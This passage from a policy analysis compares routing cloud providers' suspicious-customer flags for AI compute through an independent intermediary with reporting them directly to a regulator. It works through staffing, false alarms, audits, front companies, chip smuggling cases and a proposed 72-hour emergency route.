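| Intermediary at half capacity, unread files stay closed | 7 | 13 | 10 |
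| Intermediary at half capacity, regulator examines everything it did not send | 16 | 4 | 400 |

The first two rows differ only in exposure. An intermediary would catch as many illicit customers as equally good examiners at the regulator, but it would keep the files of about 380 honest customers from the government.

If the intermediary loses half its staff and leaves half the flags unread, it misses 13 illicit customers instead of six. The share of its referrals that are correct stays at 42 per cent, because the files it does read are no worse than before. A regulator that judged the intermediary by the quality of its referrals would see no decline and might attribute the drop in referrals to better behaviour by customers. The intermediary should therefore publish how many flags it received, how many its staff read and how long the rest have waited.

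Direct access makes up for the lost staff. The regulator examines the unread files and re-examines those the intermediary dismissed, so the two together identify 16 illicit customers. This takes more work in total, and it opens the files of all 400 honest customers to the regulator. Compared with using the half-staffed intermediary alone, about 45 honest customers lose their confidentiality for each additional illicit customer identified. If the intermediary had all its staff, direct access would identify only about three more illicit customers, and about 130 honest customers would lose their confidentiality for each one. The argument for direct access is therefore much stronger when the intermediary is short of staff.

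Over-reporting could do more damage than losing staff. If fear of fines led providers to flag 20 per cent of honest customers instead of 2 per cent, they would submit about 4,000 flags. An intermediary staffed to read 418 would read about one in ten and identify one or two of the 20 illicit customers. At 20 hours a file, it would need about 47 examiners to read them all, compared with about five at the 2 per cent rate.

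Giving the job to the regulator would not solve the staffing problem. According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use controlled goods, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. He estimates that private auditors would need about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half the number of checks BIS now makes on all controlled goods. The inspections would cost about 2.5 million dollars a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. Vetting customers would probably cost more per case, because establishing who controls a company is harder than counting chips.

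Britain's consent regime shows that a deadline can keep the queue short. Missing the deadline would do less harm in compute than in banking. A cloud provider could let a customer start and cut it off later, as Egan and Heim point out, whereas a bank may be unable to recover a payment. But cutting off access does not recover a model the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere.

### Whether the regulator must report back

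Outside Germany, FIUs seldom learn what became of their reports, and American officials say that tracking so many would cost too much. The compute regulator would receive only 34 referrals a year, so it could reply to each one within 90 days with one of four answers: violation found, no violation found, still investigating, or not examined. The last answer would help the intermediary tell whether its referrals were bad or the regulator was too busy to use good ones. Such brief answers would also reveal little about an investigation. The intermediary could then tell providers which of their flags had been useful, feedback that Dutch banks seldom get.

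Replies cover only the customers the intermediary referred, so someone has to review the dismissed files to find out how many illicit customers it wrongly dismissed. A random sample would work poorly. In the example, the 384 dismissed files contain about four illicit customers, and a one-in-ten sample would miss all of them about two times in three.

The regulator could instead submit decoy applications from invented companies with false owners and plausible papers. If the intermediary caught 40 out of 50, its detection rate for decoys of that quality would be 80 per cent, give or take about 11 percentage points. The test's value would depend on the quality of the forgeries, but it would produce a detection rate, which none of the six FIUs publishes.

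### Who audits access

Auditors criticised both FinCEN and AUSTRAC for failing to check the agencies that searched their data. Both units depended on those agencies for support and feedback. The auditor of a compute-vetting intermediary should therefore be independent of both the intermediary and the regulator, just as Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who audits FINTRAC, is independent of it.

The auditor would check which employees opened which files and whether the regulator had good reason for its questions. If the regulator asked about a few hundred names a year, the auditor could read every request instead of spot-checking.

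Under Grunewald's plan, auditing firms would compete for importers' business. This should keep costs down, but it also gives firms a reason to be lenient, a problem most FIUs do not have. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise the firm for not carrying it out, but this would catch a firm that skipped inspections more easily than one that accepted a doubtful explanation. Funding examiners through a levy on providers and assigning cases at random would remove the customer's choice of examiner, but also some of the competition.

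### Where compute differs from banking

There are far fewer companies to supervise in compute than in banking. About 335,000 banks and other businesses file reports with FinCEN, while Egan and Heim expect their scheme to affect only a few providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, so a verification system would need the agreement of fewer parties.

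Having few customers and providers mostly helps an intermediary. Its staff could know each large customer well, and a provider could telephone an examiner instead of filing a standard report. If the scheme covered only the 200 largest customers, the providers in the example would raise about four false alarms a year. But secrecy is harder to keep with few customers. If only six companies in the world could afford a certain order, the regulator might be able to work out who had placed one from just a monthly total of clearances. An intermediary that earned its fees from five providers would also find it hard to offend any of them.

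Trade secrets are a reason to have an intermediary, but they also make its analysis harder. AI companies have more to lose than most bank customers if a file leaks, and they can afford lawyers to resist handing it to a government. An intermediary that promised to keep the file to itself might get fuller answers. But while a bank can see a suspicious payment, a cloud provider normally sees only how much computing a customer uses and what kind of job it resembles, so the intermediary would have to judge a customer's purpose largely from papers the customer supplied. Its files would also attract spies, because they would show what every large developer was planning.

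*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a way to learn more about customers who use AI models hosted by a cloud provider without reading all their logs. Software would keep and inspect particular logs only when a highly precise signal pointed to a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The signal would have to be much more precise than the providers' flags in the example, 96 per cent of which were wrong. The paper also suggests that such misuse may not always use enough computing to stand out.

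State-backed front companies are the greatest difficulty. Money launderers also use shell companies, but they want to keep most of their money, whereas a government can run a real business at a loss for years, with real staff and tax returns. Such a business would pass most document checks. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the recent diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei showed how Chinese firms can exploit shell companies and intermediary design firms.

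Physical inspection can also fail. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with dummies carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

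These cases undermine the example's assumption that errors are independent. Documents good enough to fool a provider will probably also fool an intermediary and then a regulator who read the same documents. A second examination therefore adds much less than the table suggests, unless the second examiner knows something the first did not. An intermediary knows more than any one provider because it sees orders from all of them, but it knows less than an intelligence agency.

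*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its computing among others, including providers in other countries. An American intermediary could detect a split among American providers, but usually not one that extends abroad. Banks face the same problem, but nearly 200 countries have an FIU that can answer a foreign request, and no such network exists for compute.

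Speed matters in both fields, but a long delay can make vetting useless for compute. An American bank normally has 30 days to file a SAR after it detects suspicious facts. If a provider took that long and the intermediary then worked at FINTRAC's pace, the regulator would hear about a suspicious training run after five months, long after a 75-day run had ended. Checking customers before they start avoids most of this delay, but it doesn't help with a customer who changes plans halfway through.

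Avellar and Grunewald warn that developing weapons of mass destruction may take only a modest amount of computing, which a determined group could obtain at home or through smuggling. Lowering the order-size threshold to catch such a group would bring thousands of ordinary customers into the scheme, along with the false alarms in the example. The problem would be the same with an intermediary or with direct reporting.

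### The case for direct reporting, and an emergency route

The case for having providers report directly to the government is strongest for the largest projects and the most capable adversaries. The government may be the only party that knows a customer's quiet Singaporean shareholder once worked for a foreign intelligence service. It can recognise his name in a provider's report, but it may never think to ask an intermediary about him. Each extra examiner can also dismiss a good lead, and the regulator will not discover the mistake if it never sees the file.

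Direct reporting would also do little harm to privacy at this scale. Most of those exposed would be large companies, and four false alarms a year among 200 customers would reveal far less than a database of other people's bank transfers. A supporter of direct reporting could reasonably say that an intermediary would require months of legislation and create a new target for spies, while keeping only four files a year from the government.

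The argument weakens as the scheme grows. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes BIS as chronically understaffed and its enforcement of chip controls as too slow and reactive. Sending BIS 418 flags a year would add to its officials' workload. Foreign customers who distrust the US government might also move to providers outside its reach, where neither BIS nor an intermediary would learn anything about them.

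An emergency route would answer the objection about speed without opening the ordinary files. American banks already have one for violations that need immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme. The bank must telephone a law-enforcement agency at once and file its SAR afterwards. Stockbrokers face a similar rule, according to the eCFR, and can also call a FinCEN hotline about suspected terrorism. A federal law on electronic communications lets a provider give the government a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, according to the text on FindLaw. That law doesn't require disclosure, and its wording fits messages better than a training run.

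FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud recover money that has gone abroad, gives some idea of what a fast channel can achieve. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million through the programme, and foreign partners froze half of that. But these cases start with someone who knows he has been robbed, and a dangerous computing job may have no victim to raise the alarm until it is too late.

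For compute, the route could work like this:

1. A provider that sees signs of an immediate danger to life, or of a serious cyberattack in progress, telephones the government and the intermediary at the same time.
2. It gives the customer's name and the facts that point to the danger, but not the rest of the file.
3. It may suspend the job for up to 72 hours, with the same kind of legal protection that banks have when they report.
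4. The intermediary reviews the call within those 72 hours. The suspension ends unless the government has obtained a legal order by then.
5. The independent auditor later checks every call, and publishes how many there were and how many proved justified.

The definition of an emergency would have to be narrow, because a provider that fears a fine has good reason to call whenever it is unsure. If providers in the example used the emergency route for one flag in ten, and chose those flags no more carefully than the rest, the government would receive about 42 calls a year. About 40 of them would concern honest customers, twice as many as the intermediary would refer through the ordinary route.
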